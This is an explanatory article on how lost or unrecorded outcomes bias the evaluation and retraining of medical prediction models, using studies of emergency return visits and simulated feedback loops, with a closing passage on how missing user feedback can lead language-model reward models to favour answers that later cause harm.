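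Lost labels usually make a model look worse. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2017) reports that scores typically come out too low when evaluators count unlabelled cases as negative. In the usual setting, the model correctly flagged some of the hidden cases, and these count as false alarms. If the hospital lost 30% of strokes among flagged patients too, its file would contain 84 caught strokes and 56 missed ones. Measured sensitivity would still be correct at 60%, but the share of flags that were correct would appear to be 8.4% instead of 12%. Sensitivity is inflated in the emergency department because the lost strokes are all ones the model missed.

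Fogliato and colleagues worked out how far such losses can move an error rate. Suppose the hospital knew that 24 strokes were missing from its file, but not which patients had them. The miss rate calculated from the file is 32%. The true rate could be as low as 28%, if the model had flagged all 24 patients, or as high as 40%, if it had flagged none. They also proved that the measured miss rate is too low whenever the model is less likely to flag a hidden failure than a recorded one. They expect this to be normal in criminal justice, where the hidden failures are offences that never led to an arrest.

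### The decision affects the capture rate

In the emergency department, the model's decision pushes the miss rate to the 40% end. The scan immediately reveals every stroke in a flagged patient, so the only strokes that can be missed are in patients the model cleared to go home.

Researchers who study diagnostic tests call a related problem differential verification bias. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021) write in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high. According to *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, however, the direction of the bias can vary. It depends on what kind of mistake the weaker check makes. Here, the weaker check is waiting to see who comes back. It misses strokes but rarely records one that didn't happen, so it inflates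 sensitivity and barely affects specificity.

The difference in capture also creates an artificial jump in the recorded stroke rate at the model's threshold. Suppose the threshold is 5%. Patients with a true risk of 5.1% get a scan, and the file shows a stroke in 5.1% of them. Patients with a true risk of 4.9% go home, and at 70% capture the file shows a stroke in only 3.4% of them. The recorded rate is about 50% higher in the first group, although the two groups have nearly the same true risk. A later section covers what happens when the hospital repeatedly retrains on such data.

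Comparisons between models are also biased towards whichever model was in use when staff collected the records. Suppose a developer runs a new model on the same 10,000 patients, and it also flags 1,000. It catches 90 of the strokes that the old model caught and 40 of the 80 that the old model missed. Its true sensitivity is 130 out of 200, or 65%, against the old model's 60%. But only 28 of the 40 strokes that the new model alone caught are on file, and the other 12 count as false alarms. The new model therefore scores 118 out of 176, or 67%, against 68% for the old one, so the hospital would keep the worse model.

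### Why a held-out test set agrees with the model

A held-out test set, made up of patients from the same file who were left out of training, shows whether the model has merely memorised its examples. It can't reveal lost failures, because they are missing from the test labels too. For patients from the far side of town, the model predicts a risk of 2.0%, and 2.0% of those in the test set have a recorded failure. The model is perfectly calibrated by the usual check, even though the true risk is 4%. A larger test set would only increase confidence in the 2.0% figure.

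Such a model accurately predicts how likely this hospital is to record a failure, which differs from how likely a failure is to occur. *Explainable AI reveals temporal risk pathways in fall prediction* acknowledges this about a model that uses diagnosis codes from a single health system. The codes probably miss falls that caused no injury and falls treated elsewhere, so the model in effect predicts falls that led to a medical visit. The paper defends this target by arguing that such falls matter most. That is a reasonable defense for missing falls without injury, but a broken hip treated at another hospital matters just as much as one treated within the system.

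In a simulation, researchers can check predictions against the truth. In *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*, Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026) simulated a disease that doctors tested for less often in one group of patients. If doctors had tested this group as often as everyone else, it would have had 34% more diagnoses than an ordinary model predicted.

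Outside a simulation, checking requires outcomes from another source. Kar, Bessette and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of electronic health record discontinuity on prediction modeling*, linked the records of two Massachusetts hospital networks to claims from Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, which pays for care wherever the patient gets it. They developed models on one network and tested them on the other. For the four in five patients least likely to get most of their care within one network, the test network's records contained only 28% of the heart attacks and strokes found in the records and claims combined. The model for these events had an AUROC of 0.750 when tested against the network's records alone and 0.659 when the claims were included. The network's records contained 80% of deaths, and the AUROC for deaths was almost the same with or without the claims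 (0.743 and 0.744).

*The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) used blood tests that did not depend on any doctor's decision. UK Biobank, a large health study, tested participants when they joined between 2006 and 2010, whether or not they seemed ill. Among the 186,449 participants in the analysis, 62% of those with haemoglobin in the anaemic range had no diagnosis or treatment on record. The figure was 32% for poor kidney function and 19% for diabetes.

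A single abnormal result doesn't establish a diagnosis, and a doctor may reasonably decide not to code a borderline one. But borderline results probably don't explain all the missing diagnoses. Many of the participants with poor kidney function and no diagnosis later had an abnormal result at their own general practice. Only 37% of them had a diagnosis on record within a year of that result, so the rest remained unlabeled even though their practice had the evidence.

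How often conditions were recorded also varied with the information a model would use. Jeong and colleagues used age, recent clinic visits and similar data to predict how likely each person with diabetes-range blood sugar was to have a record of it. Of the tenth with the lowest predicted likelihood, 20% had a record, compared with 98% of the highest tenth. Doctors recorded anaemia more often in participants from the most deprived areas and in non-white participants, so recording was not always worse for disadvantaged groups. The severity of the anaemia did not explain the difference.

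Jeong and colleagues then trained models to choose which people without a diagnosis should have a blood test. When a tenth of them could be tested, models trained on recorded diagnoses found 23% to 29% fewer people with abnormal values than models trained on the blood results. The training populations also differed, which may explain part of the gap. When only the labels differed, the gap was 8% to 20%.

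They also scored the anaemia models separately against the diagnoses doctors recorded over the next five years and the blood results from the day of enrolment. Among models trained on four different kinds of label, the model that ranked first on later diagnoses ranked last on the blood results. A developer with only the medical records would have chosen that model.

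## How often medical errors surface at another hospital

The invented emergency department learned of 70% of the strokes it missed. Researchers with records from many hospitals can look for the real figure by following patients between hospitals. Most have counted return visits, meaning visits for any reason within a few days of an earlier one.

The most often quoted figures come from *Revisit rates and associated costs after an emergency department encounter* (Duseja, Bardach and colleagues, 2015), which covers adults who visited emergency departments in six US states between 2006 and 2010, 58 million patients according to NEJM Clinician. Within three days, 8.2% of them made another visit, and 32% of those visits were to a different hospital. A hospital that checked only its own records would therefore find a return rate of about 5.6% and miss the 2.6% of patients who went elsewhere.

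*Bouncing Back Elsewhere* (Shy, Loo and colleagues, 2018) found a much smaller share: 11% of returns within 72 hours were to a different site. The study used a health information exchange, a network through which hospitals share patient records, that covered 31 emergency departments. Over five years, there were 841,259 returns to the same site and 107,713 to a different one. The trade article *Beware Exposure if ‘Bouncebacks’ Don’t Return to Same ED* (2018) mistakenly gives the total number of visits to the 31 departments, more than 12 million, as the number of returns.

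The article also reports that, at the department whose patients were most likely to go elsewhere, including other hospitals raised the number of known returns by 52%. This means that 34% of its returns (52 of every 152) were to other hospitals. That share, the highest in this network, was close to the average in the six states.

A Florida study of almost 10 million visits found a rate close to the six-state figure. Penn LDI's *Chart of the Day* reports that almost a third of returns within a month were to a different hospital. Records from every hospital in the same county would have captured 92% of returns, so most patients who went to a different hospital stayed in the same county.

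*Timing and Location of Emergency Department Revisits* (2018) covered 4.3 million discharges of children from 261 emergency departments in Maryland and New York. Counting only returns to the same hospital missed 17.4% of their revisits.

### Why the share runs from a tenth to a third

| | Patients | Follow-up | Returns that went elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shy and colleagues | All ages, 31 departments in one exchange | 72 hours | 11% |
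| *Timing and Location of Emergency Department Revisits* | Children, two states | 7 days | 17% |
| Florida study | Adults, one state | 30 days | Almost a third |
| Duseja and colleagues | Adults, six states | 3 days | 32% |

Much of the difference probably comes from how many hospitals each data source covered. The state databases cover hospitals across a whole state, while the exchange covered only 31 of the many sites in the New York metropolitan area and missed returns to the others. An earlier study of the same exchange, *Increased Identification of Emergency Department 72-hour Returns Using Multihospital Health Information Exchange* (2016), also used a smaller network of 11 sites that preceded it. The researchers found more returns when more hospitals shared their data, so the 11% is best read as a minimum.

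The share of returns that go to another hospital also varies by department. In the children's study, it was 28.1% for the departments that saw the fewest children and 14.5% for those that saw the most. Because the busiest departments contributed most of the visits, the overall share was lower than the median department's 21.9%. In New York, the odds that a return was to a different site were 73% higher for departments with many others nearby.

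Longer follow-up does not explain the higher shares, because in Florida the share that went elsewhere was even larger in the first 48 hours than over the month. Some of those early "returns" could be transfers between hospitals recorded as a discharge and a new visit. Lin, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home*, excluded visits on the day of an admission or the day before it for this reason. If the return studies counted many transfers, their shares are too high.

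### Newer figures, and hospitals that look better than they are

The six-state data end in 2010, but *Influence of Previous Emergency Department Visit Information on Care of Current Patients* still gives 8.2% and 32% as the US rates. The more recent national figures are for patients readmitted after a hospital stay. *Care fragmentation and readmission mortality and length of stay* reports that 24.0% to 25.7% of US readmissions within 30 days in 2018–2020 were to a different hospital. These patients were sicker to begin with than most people an emergency department sends home, so the figure is only a rough guide.

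*Private-Sector Readmissions for Inpatient Surgery in Veterans Health Administration Hospitals* shows what such losses do to a hospital's apparent performance. The study covered 104 hospitals in the US government's health system for veterans and added readmissions to hospitals outside that system. On average, 22.3% of readmissions after surgery were outside it. The researchers then divided the hospitals into two equal groups according to their outside readmissions:

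| | Fewer outside readmissions | More outside readmissions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of readmissions outside the system | 16.1% | 28.6% |
| Readmission rate in the system's own records | 11.6% | 9.7% |
| Readmission rate with outside hospitals included | 13.9% | 13.5% |

The second group did clearly better in the system's own records. When outside hospitals are included, the difference nearly disappears, and what remains could easily be chance. Someone who used the internal figures to decide which hospitals to learn from would mostly be choosing those whose patients went elsewhere. Anyone comparing a model's results across sites could make the same mistake.

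### Most returns are not errors

A return visit is weak evidence that anybody made a mistake. Some patients come back because a doctor told them to, and others because their illness got worse in a way nobody could have foreseen. Duseja and colleagues could not tell these returns from those caused by poor care, and Shy's team did not look for errors. *Inpatient Outcomes Following a Return Visit to the Emergency Department* cites estimates that 5–10% of return visits involve a potential deficiency in care. At that rate, four to eight of the 82 returns per 1,000 patients in the six states would involve a potential deficiency.

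The return studies measure what share of return visits one hospital's records miss, not how many diagnoses were wrong. That share can inform the capture rate if misdiagnosed patients go to another hospital about as often as other returning patients, but they might not. Planned check-ups presumably happen mostly at the original hospital, which would make the overall share too low for errors. Frequent emergency department visitors push it the other way. In a New York health information exchange, 29% of them used more than one department over a year, according to HealthExec's *HIE data better identifies ED usage than single sites*.

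At one medical center, 9,157 adults went home from the emergency department between October 2015 and March 2018 with a diagnosis of harmless headache. Within a year, 57 of them were hospitalized with cerebrovascular disease (disorders of the brain's blood vessels, including stroke). Of those 57, 25 (44%) were admitted to a different hospital, and researchers found them only through a regional exchange of health records. With so few patients, the underlying share could be between about 32% and 57%.

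Not all 57 were missed diagnoses. Half of the admissions came more than 107 days after the headache visit, and doctors probably could not have detected a stroke three months before it happened. But there are some signs of error. Doctors had documented fewer than two parts of the neurological examination for 30% of the patients who were later admitted, compared with 11% of similar patients who were not.

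The closest match to the invented example is a study of dizzy patients. *Cumulative Incidence of Stroke Disability and Mortality Following Emergency Department Discharge* (Kerber, Sangha and colleagues, 2026) followed 77,315 patients whom Kaiser Permanente Southern California sent home from its emergency departments between 2016 and 2020. Kaiser runs 13 medical centers in the region and also insures its patients, so it receives a claim when another hospital treats one of them. Within 30 days, 94 of the patients were hospitalized with a stroke. Kaiser learned of 20 of these strokes (21%) only from the claims.

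Without the claims, the capture rate is therefore 79%, a little better than the 70% in the invented example. But the centers in this network share one record system. A single center with access only to its own records would also miss the strokes for which its patients went to the other twelve.

The invented example's rate of missed strokes, one for every 113 patients sent home, looks much too high. Kerber and colleagues found one for about every 830. They argue that even this overstates the misses, because more than half of the strokes were in the front part of the brain, where strokes do not usually cause dizziness, and some patients may have had high blood pressure that caused both the dizziness and, later, the stroke. Lin, Burke and colleagues found a similar problem among older Americans who entered hospital with one of ten emergency conditions. In the nine days before, 4.5% had gone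 home from an emergency department, compared with 1.2% of similar people before a randomly chosen date, an excess of 3.2%.

Still, the risk after these visits is not just background. Liberman, Zhang and colleagues, in *Short-term stroke risk after emergency department treat-and-release headache visit*, found that about one in 700 headache patients sent home had a stroke admission within 30 days. After adjustment for age, health and other differences, the risk was 2.7 times as high as for patients who had come in with kidney-stone pain. (Working out which later admissions were errors takes methods like those of Newman-Toker and colleagues, which a later section covers.)

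Each lost label matters more when the outcome is rare. At Kerber's rate, a department that sends home 5,000 dizzy patients a year will have about six who enter hospital with a stroke within a month. If the department never learns of between a fifth and a third of those strokes, it will retrain its model on four or five stroke cases and label the other one or two patients as healthy.

### The worst outcomes may be the hardest to see

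Kaiser's own records captured mild strokes better than severe ones. Outside claims were the only record of the stroke for 15% of the 61 patients who went home afterward, and for 33% of the 33 who died or went to a care facility or hospice. Kerber and colleagues found four more people who died of a stroke without a hospital stay for it, and these deaths appeared only in the National Death Index, a central register of US deaths. Counting those four, Kaiser's own records held 22 of 37 disabling or fatal strokes (59%), compared with 85% of the milder ones.

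The numbers are small, and chance could account for much of the gap, but it is consistent with national readmission data, in which patients readmitted to a different hospital had 18–20% higher odds of dying there in 2018–2019. Sicker patients may end up at whichever hospital is nearest, or the new hospital may treat them less well because it doesn't know their history. The national data can't distinguish between these explanations.

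Studies of return visits miss patients who die at home. In *Suicide in adults within 30 days of discharge from hospital emergency department*, 356 of 453,599 patients sent home from one hospital's emergency department died at home within 30 days, or about one in 1,270. Older patients die far more often. In *Ambulatory Follow-up and Outcomes Among Medicare Beneficiaries After Emergency Department Discharge*, 1.4% died within 30 days, at home or elsewhere. Many of these people were old or already very ill, and neither figure is a count of errors.

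A hospital can find out about deaths more easily than about strokes treated elsewhere. *The Value of Emergency Care Data Set (ECDS) Presentation Codes* describes two ways that Addenbrooke's Hospital in Cambridge, England, learns of deaths. Family doctors notify the hospital when a patient dies outside it, and an administrator checks recent and current patients against a national register each week. Neither method detects a stroke that a patient survives at another hospital.

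### Who goes elsewhere

Some patients are more likely than others to go elsewhere when they return for care, and the resulting gaps in a hospital's records can reverse a model's ranking of patients. Among returning patients in New York, men had 27% higher odds than women of going to a different site, and people aged 65 or over had 45% lower odds than younger people. Surprisingly, patients who lived in the same county as the hospital were more likely to go elsewhere, possibly only because people from further away went home to hospitals outside the exchange.

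If 15% of younger patients' returns go to another hospital, the New York odds ratio implies about 9% for older patients. The first hospital then records 85% of younger patients' returns and 91% of older patients'. That gap would make the younger group look safer when it was really at higher risk, but only if its true risk was no more than about 7% higher. The same odds ratio can hide a larger difference in risk at a hospital that misses more returns. If 40% of younger patients' returns go elsewhere, the capture rates are 60% and 73%, and the younger group can look safer even when its true risk is up to 22% higher.

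Poorer patients are also harder to follow. *Care Fragmentation Following Hospitalization for Atrial Fibrillation in the United States* studied people with a common heart rhythm disorder that raises the risk of stroke. Among those readmitted within 30 days, 27% of patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, went to a different hospital, compared with 21% of other patients. Cerebrovascular events made up a larger share of readmissions to other hospitals than to the original one, so strokes were again among the outcomes the original hospital was more likely to miss. Among people with frequent hospital stays, *Super fragmented* found that those who used three or more hospitals in a year were most often there for chronic illness, psychiatric disease or substance abuse, and were more likely to leave against medical advice.

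Patient files usually include age and insurance, so a developer could look for these differences, but they don't usually include the patient's opinion of the hospital. *Association of distance between hospitals and volume of shared admissions* notes that people who are unhappy with their earlier care may deliberately go somewhere else. A patient who got worse after a doctor sent them home with a harmless diagnosis has an obvious reason to be unhappy. If many such patients choose another hospital, a department will capture fewer of its errors than its share of ordinary returns suggests. None of these studies measured how large that difference is.

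## What repeated retraining does to hidden errors

A hospital never learns of some missed strokes but does learn of others, so retraining sometimes corrects the model gradually. But the model's estimate determines who gets a scan, and a scan ensures that a stroke is recorded. An estimate that starts too low can therefore stay too low, no matter how often the hospital retrains.

### How a group gets stuck

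Suppose a group of patients has a true stroke risk of 4%, and the hospital scans everyone whose estimated risk is at least 3%. The first version of the model estimates the group's risk at 2.5%, perhaps because its training data contained few such patients, so the hospital sends them all home. Each year the hospital retrains the model on that year's records.

If every stroke is recorded, the data show that 4% of the group had a stroke. One round of retraining corrects the model's estimate to 4%, and the hospital starts scanning these patients.

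Suppose the hospital captures only 70% of the strokes among patients it sends home. Recorded risk is true risk times the capture rate, so recorded risk is 2.8%. Retraining has moved the estimate in the right direction but not past the threshold. The hospital therefore sends the group home again, captures 70% of the strokes again and arrives at the same 2.8%. If the group has 1,000 patients a year, the hospital sends home 40 people with a stroke every year.

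| | First estimate | After one round | After every later round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full capture | 2.5% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 70% capture | 2.5% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 70% capture, higher first estimate | 3.5% | 4.0% | 4.0% |

The last row shows the same group at the same hospital, but with a first estimate of 3.5%. The hospital would have scanned everyone in the group and found every stroke, so the estimate would have stayed above the threshold. Two hospitals with identical patients and capture rates could disagree permanently about who needs a scan, only because their first estimates differed by one percentage point.

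Write p for the group's true risk, c for the capture rate among patients sent home, t for the threshold and r(n) for the estimate after n rounds. Then

r(n+1) = p if r(n) ≥ t

r(n+1) = c · p if r(n) < t

A group that needs scans but starts below the threshold stays there if c · p < t, or

c < t / p

Here t / p is 3% divided by 4%, or 0.75, so a capture rate of 70% preserves the error and 80% would remove it. At 70% capture, the error can persist for any group with a true risk between 3% and about 4.3%. At 50% capture, the range extends to 6%. Retraining therefore corrects the error for the groups at highest risk but can preserve it for groups moderately above the threshold.

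Real stroke counts vary from year to year, so the hospital may start scanning a group by chance. Among 1,000 patients sent home, it expects 28 recorded strokes, but in about 38% of years it will record 30 or more and start scanning. Among 100,000 patients, the chance of reaching the same rate in a given year is less than one in 10,000. The error is therefore more likely to persist with more data, because the estimate varies less.

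Doctors who disagree with the model can free the group too. If they scan a random sixth of it anyway, the overall capture rate rises to 75%, which is just enough. (A later section covers scanning some patients on purpose for this reason.)

Keeping all the old records can slow the correction of a hidden error. Suppose the hospital records a rate of 2.8% for ten years, then scans the whole group for one year and finds the true rate of 4%. The average over eleven years is 2.9%, so the retrained model clears the group again. A second full year of scans would be needed to bring the average up to 3%.

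### Twenty years of simulated updates

Adam, Chang and colleagues introduced the idea that a medical model's errors could corrupt the labels later used to update it, in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (2020). They simulated this with intensive care records and found that if doctors always followed the model, its false positive rate grew with each update.

*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) is the fuller study. Its models predicted whether an intensive care patient would die within 48 hours, using about 31,000 samples from a Boston hospital. The researchers trained the first models on data from 1996 to 1998, then updated them every year and tested each version on the following year's patients, up to 2019.

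The errors that changed labels were false alarms. A model might wrongly predict that a patient will die, and doctors might then switch to palliative care. When the patient dies, the record appears to confirm the prediction. In the simulation, every false alarm changed a survivor's label to a death. The researchers describe this as a worst case with fully automated decisions. They warn that someone who had only the altered labels could see stable or improving performance while the model got worse. A silent trial, in which a hospital runs a model without showing doctors its predictions, can't reveal the problem either, because the predictions don't affect anyone's care.

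The choice of threshold made a large difference. The threshold with the best initial F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct, raised a false alarm for 19% of survivors. A stricter threshold raised false alarms for 9% and scored slightly lower at first, but the models updated under it ranked patients better on average after 2002.

Model size had no clear effect at an initial false alarm rate of 10%. At 20%, the largest neural network deteriorated much faster than logistic regression, the simplest model tested, although the large network did better when the labels were not corrupted. Large networks can fit wrong labels more closely. Dropout and weight decay, two standard ways of limiting this, slowed the decline substantially.

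Adam and colleagues also tried several ways to clean the data before each update:

- Discarding every patient whom the model had flagged worked best on the intensive care data.
- Giving less weight to examples that conflicted with a clean validation set came next, but it slowed learning when the labels were fine.
- Adjusting the predictions for the model's known error rate helped too, and cost little.
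- Searching for individual wrong labels mostly failed. On a credit dataset, none of the three search methods found the corrupted labels more often than guessing would.

Adam and colleagues write that the same results hold "symmetrically" if false negatives, such as missed strokes, change the labels, but they did not run that version. The mechanism is the same, but the amount of damage may differ. In the earlier example of 10,000 dizzy patients, the model raises 880 false alarms and misses 80 of the 200 strokes. If every false alarm were recorded as a stroke, the file would contain 1,080 strokes, most of them false. It would still contain 120 real strokes if all the missed ones went unrecorded. The worst case in the simulation also corresponds to a capture rate of zero, while the invented hospital captures 70%. The simulated decline is therefore a poor guide to how quickly unrecorded strokes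 would harm a model.

Some of the advice also changes. A hospital that doesn't record the strokes it misses should lower its threshold to flag more patients, whereas Adam and colleagues raised theirs to flag fewer. A simpler model could also spread the error. Suppose the hospital correctly scans a similar group of the same size, whose true risk is 3.1%. If a new, simpler model can't tell the two groups apart, it will give both a risk of 2.95%, the average of the stuck group's 2.8% and the other group's 3.1%. That is below the threshold, so the hospital stops scanning the second group, and from the next round their strokes start to go missing from its data too.

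### Training only on the cases with good labels

Applied to missed strokes, the best of those remedies would mean discarding the records of every patient the hospital sent home and retraining only on those it scanned. The remaining labels would be right, but the hospital would again have the selective labels problem.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies this kind of retraining. Performative prediction is the study of models that change the data later used to evaluate or retrain them. Earlier work in the field showed that if a model's influence on that data is small enough, repeated retraining settles on a stable model, meaning the best one for the data it produces. That proof assumes every case has a label.

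Valdrighi and colleagues proved that retraining only on accepted cases can produce a model as far from the stable one as the settings allow, even when nobody changes their behavior in response to the model. In their example, every applicant would repay a loan. The model has one adjustable number, and raising it increases the scores of one tenth of applicants while lowering everyone else's. If the lender had labels for all applicants, retraining would set the number to zero and the model would treat everyone alike. But the lender sees only the tenth it accepted, and all of them repay, so each update pushes the number toward its maximum. The model ends up assigning the other nine tenths the highest probability of default it can. A real model would have more than one adjustable number, so the example proves that such a failure is possible, but not how common it is.

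The proposed remedy assumes a range for each rejected applicant's chance of repaying, then trains against the worst case within that range. In a simulated lending market with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds, it came closer than any of the alternatives to the model that complete labels would have produced. Reusing data from earlier rounds hardly improved on ordinary training with only accepted applicants.

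To keep the range narrow, the lender must know how much repayment chances can differ between similar applicants, which it can't learn from accepted applicants alone. It also needs to know whose labels are missing. The emergency department doesn't know this, so it would have to treat every discharged patient's label as missing and ignore the strokes it did record.

### When the warning works

Retraining can mislead even when the records are complete, because successful treatment can make a correct warning look like a false alarm, as in the septic shock example. In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021) worked out what happens if people keep replacing the model with one fitted to such records. They compare this process to a vaccination campaign that makes influenza so rare that people reassessing the risk see no need for the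 vaccine.

In a hypothetical hospital, a group of patients has a 20% risk of a complication after discharge without treatment and a 5% risk with it. The hospital treats everyone whose estimated risk is at least 15%. The first model correctly estimates 20%, so the hospital treats these patients and records complications in 5% of them. The retrained model estimates 5%, so treatment stops and 20% have complications. The next model estimates 20% again. The estimates alternate indefinitely, which is one of the two long-run patterns that Liley and colleagues derived.

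In the other pattern, the estimates settle down. This can happen if doctors do a little more for each extra point of risk. Suppose that each point in the score lowers the actual risk by three quarters of a point. Successive estimates are then 20%, 5%, 16.3% and 7.8%, and they converge on about 11.4%. At that point, the score matches the patients' actual risk after doctors have responded to it, but it does not tell a doctor what the risk would be without treatment. Liley and colleagues showed that acting on such a stable score does not generally prevent as many bad outcomes as the available resources could. They suggested, among other solutions, leaving some patients without a score so that their outcomes show the untreated risk, but those patients lose whatever benefit the score brings.

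The alternating pattern at least exposes the error, because patients fall ill once treatment stops. Missing outcome records can hide it. If the hospital records only 70% of complications among untreated patients, the recorded rate after treatment stops is 14%, which is below the 15% threshold, so treatment never resumes. In this case the model's success starts the lock-in, because preventing complications first lowered the estimated risk.

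A larger simulation found similar problems in hospital data. It used 130,000 critical care admissions from two institutions to examine retraining a model after use, building a new model after another was already in use, and running two models at once (Belli, 2023, *Study evaluates the effectiveness of predictive AI in healthcare settings, identifies shortcomings*). ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that using models to improve predictions of death and acute kidney injury could impair the performance of existing ones. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid, one of the researchers, recommends that hospitals record which patients a model's predictions affected. Without that record, people retraining the model cannot tell patients who were never in danger from those whom a warning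 helped.

### How an update can push patients below the line

The group became stuck only because its first estimate was too low. An update can produce an estimate that is too low, even for patients whom the previous version flagged. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (Siddappa, Raju and colleagues, 2026) examines updates that add laboratory results to a model when some patients have not yet had any tests.

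They used 78,475 emergency department visits and made each prediction three hours after arrival, when 83% of patients had laboratory results. One updated model used the old inputs, and another also used the laboratory results. Each flagged the 20% of patients whom it considered most likely to need admission to the hospital. The researchers then counted how many of the patients who were in fact admitted had been on the list:

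| | Ordinary retraining | Update with laboratory results |
|---|---|---|
| All admitted patients | 35.9% | 38.4% |
| Admitted patients without laboratory results | 18.8% | 4.2% |

The updated model performed better overall but nearly stopped flagging untested patients. Results were almost the same at a second hospital, where flagging among untested patients fell from 22.6% to 4.9%. Using a fixed risk threshold instead of a top-20% list did not prevent the drop.

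Most of it came from the model learning that a patient without tests is probably at lower risk. That is true on average, and the model's probabilities for untested patients became more accurate. About 23% of these patients were later admitted. The ordinary retrained model had predicted 34%, and the updated model predicted 27%. But the updated model was no better at ranking untested patients against each other, so the sick ones moved down the overall ranking along with the rest.

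Using separate thresholds for patients with and without tests brought the share of untested admitted patients who were on the list back to 18.7%, while the overall share stayed at 38.1%. The correction was less complete for untested Black patients at the first hospital, whose share was 11.7%, compared with 14.2% under ordinary retraining.

Siddappa and colleagues simulated single updates on past records in which every patient's admission status was known, so their study does not show lock-in. Admission is also partly a doctor's choice, and doctors may order tests because they already expect to admit someone. When the researchers predicted intensive care or death instead, the loss was smaller. A top-5% list caught 22.7% of the untested patients who had that outcome, compared with 30.7% after ordinary retraining. Still, if an update of this kind moved untested patients below a threshold at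 a hospital that never learns of some of its misses, later retraining might not move them back above it.

### Whether it would be better not to retrain

Leaving a model unchanged doesn't correct its errors either. If the hospital had never retrained, the model would have kept estimating a 2.5% risk for the group whose actual risk was 4%, and the hospital would have sent home the same patients. Patients and treatments also change. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study in which performance declined over time in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets from several fields. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a simulation in which retrained sepsis models did better than unchanged ones through shifts such as the COVID-19 pandemic.

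Retraining can help even when a hospital fails to record some adverse outcomes. Suppose a group's true risk rises permanently from 2% to 6%. A model that isn't retrained keeps sending these patients home. If the hospital records 70% of their adverse outcomes, its data show a risk of 4.2%, and the retrained model starts flagging the group.

A temporary change can have the opposite result. Suppose that a correctly flagged group has a true risk of 4%, which drops to 2% for one unusual year and then returns to 4%. The model retrained on that year's data clears the group. The group's recorded rate the next year is only 2.8%, so later retrained models keep clearing it. An unchanged model would have flagged the group throughout, though some scans in the unusual year would have been unnecessary.

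Training on several years together would have prevented this, since five years at 4% and one at 2% average 3.7%. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* also reports research in which retraining on the full history was more robust than updating on recent data alone. Adam and colleagues found that frequent updates did more damage than rare ones only when each update discarded older data. Their oldest data predated the model and had clean labels. Old records protect a model if they come from a time when the hospital found the group's strokes, but records from years when it missed them entrench the error.

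Retraining also has theoretical support. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, repeated retraining finds the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model, even when the model's influence is much larger. For example, if clicks on a website depend 90% on how prominently it displays an item and 10% on the item's quality, repeated retraining will eventually rank items by quality.

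That result is less reassuring for the hospital than it seems, because only the ranking survives and the hospital's threshold depends on the absolute risk. If feedback is stronger for some patients than for others, even the ranking may be wrong. Hardt also assumes that the data respond linearly to predictions, at least after a suitable transformation. In the stroke example, however, the recorded risk jumps from 2.8% to 4% at the threshold, and this jump allows two different estimates to be stable.

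A steady supply of correct labels limits the damage in some settings. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied models whose outputs end up in their own later training data, such as automatic photo tags. If people supply m correct labels in each round and the model supplies k, and each round of training adds a bias of at most δ, the total bias never exceeds

δ · (m + k) / m

With one correct label in ten, the total bias is at most ten times the bias from a single round. The proof does not cover the emergency department, which scans only the 1,000 of its 10,000 patients with the highest scores. Those scans give reliable labels for one patient in ten, but the proof requires the correct labels to come from the same mix of cases as the rest.

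On balance, the argument favours retraining after a large and lasting change, but it is much weaker for retraining on a fixed schedule with only the latest records. *High Time for Pathology AI* takes the compatible position that retraining is an option once somebody has investigated the cause of a decline, but should not be an automatic response to every shift.

### The missing field case

The evidence that this harms medical models comes from proofs and simulations. A limited search of the medical literature found no documented case of a deployed model getting worse because a hospital retrained it on data in which the model's own use had altered or removed outcomes.

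The nearest medical example is a potential problem rather than a measured decline. It concerns SPARRA, a score that Scotland's health service gives family doctors to predict emergency hospital admissions. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes the fourth version and notes that doctors could already see scores from the third. If they acted on those scores, they may have changed the outcomes used to build the new version.

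Adam and colleagues also cite an example from outside medicine. An analysis of Zestimate, the house-price model on the property website Zillow, found that the model amplified pricing errors and inflated prices after overestimating them. This is evidence of a feedback loop in a deployed product, but it is not a case of unrecorded outcomes, because a house's sale price is recorded whether the model's estimate is too high or too low.

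The lack of a medical case is weak evidence that the problem is rare. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that a feedback loop's effects may become visible only after a model has been in use for some time. As noted earlier, developers have also updated few of the prognostic models in clinical use. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* argues that academic researchers have no systematic science of retraining. To detect lock-in, they would need several successive versions of one model and the outcomes that its hospital never received.

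## Language model users who leave before the failure appears

Companies that run language models update them far more often than hospitals update their models, and they have even less chance of learning what happened to users later. A patient whose stroke was missed usually ends up in some hospital, but someone who follows bad advice from a chatbot may never connect the result with the chatbot and has little reason to report it.

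Suppose a user asks a coding assistant for a script that deletes old backups. The script runs without errors, and the user writes "thanks" and closes the window. A week later, the script deletes a backup that the user still needs. The company's log ends with the thanks, so training on this conversation rewards the answer that caused the loss.

Most conversations contain no user reaction that could serve as a reward, such as a thumbs-up, copying the answer or an angry follow-up. A developer may therefore train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how a user would react to any answer, and use its scores as the rewards for new answers. If users tend to thank the model for scripts like the one that deleted the backup, the reward model will also give high scores to similar scripts that nobody has tried yet.

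A rating at the end of a conversation can reflect only what the user knows by then. Asking again a week later would help only if the company can still reach the user and the user has noticed the problem.

### What silence means

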